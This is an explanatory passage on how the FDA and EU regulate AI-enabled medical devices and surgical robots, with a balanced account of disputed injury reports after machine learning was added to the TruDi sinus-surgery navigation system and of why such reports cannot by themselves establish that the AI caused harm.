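The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices by several routes. A manufacturer can show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which often requires no trial in patients. An AI feature can therefore reach patients as an update to an older device that had no AI. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through "de novo" classification, as the joint-surgery system did. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, usually with clinical evidence.

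In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asked manufacturers to describe their training and test data, report performance for relevant subgroups and plan for monitoring after release. The FDA can also approve certain future changes to a model in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. This could speed up the repair of a shortcut if the approved changes include that kind of repair.

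The rules for surgical robots are still developing. The FDA has issued draft guidance and planned a two-day workshop on how to evaluate robots with autonomous or remote capabilities (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). AI and surgical robots are both among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). FDA guidance is not legally binding, but manufacturers usually follow it.

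In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation, risk management and monitoring after sale. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether a device meets the rules. The software's risk class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. The AI Act adds duties such as the data requirements of Article 10. Neither the FDA nor the EU prescribes a test for shortcuts, so a manufacturer has to include one in its risk analysis.

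### Reports about a sinus-surgery system

In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), a republished Reuters investigation, compared the reports the FDA received before and after the change.

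| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate period | 3 years | 4 years |
| Unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injuries | 8 | At least 100 |
| Reports a year | About 3 | About 25 |

At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most cases allegedly involved wrong information about where an instrument was inside the patient's head. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One lawsuit also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

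Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and any injury.

The reports can't settle the dispute. The FDA warns that they are often incomplete, sometimes duplicate one another and can't establish blame on their own. They also don't include the number of operations that used TruDi. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would hardly have changed. Other software changes or greater willingness to report problems could also have contributed to the increase. However, hospitals don't report every malfunction, so the true number could be higher.

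The AI's function also matters. Acclarent described a feature that identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a short path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports, however, concern the position of the instrument, which may come from a separate tracking system. Investigators could replay the original scans and tracking data with the AI features on and off. If the displayed position stayed wrong with them off, the AI would be an unlikely cause of that error. A large increase in reports doesn't prove that the AI caused harm, but it is a good reason to do this work.

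Such investigations are harder in surgery than in driving. A robotaxi company knows how far its cars have driven and can replay their sensor data, whereas many hospitals don't routinely store surgical video. Each surgical product is also used in far fewer cases, and a complication may appear only days or weeks later. Mascagni and colleagues note that one in seven surgical patients has a complication after the operation, often for reasons unrelated to the device. The surgeon can overrule a wrong display, which protects patients but also means that many of the system's errors don't show up in injury counts. To measure those errors, hospitals would need to record what the system displayed, what the surgeon did and where the instrument actually was, including in operations that went well.
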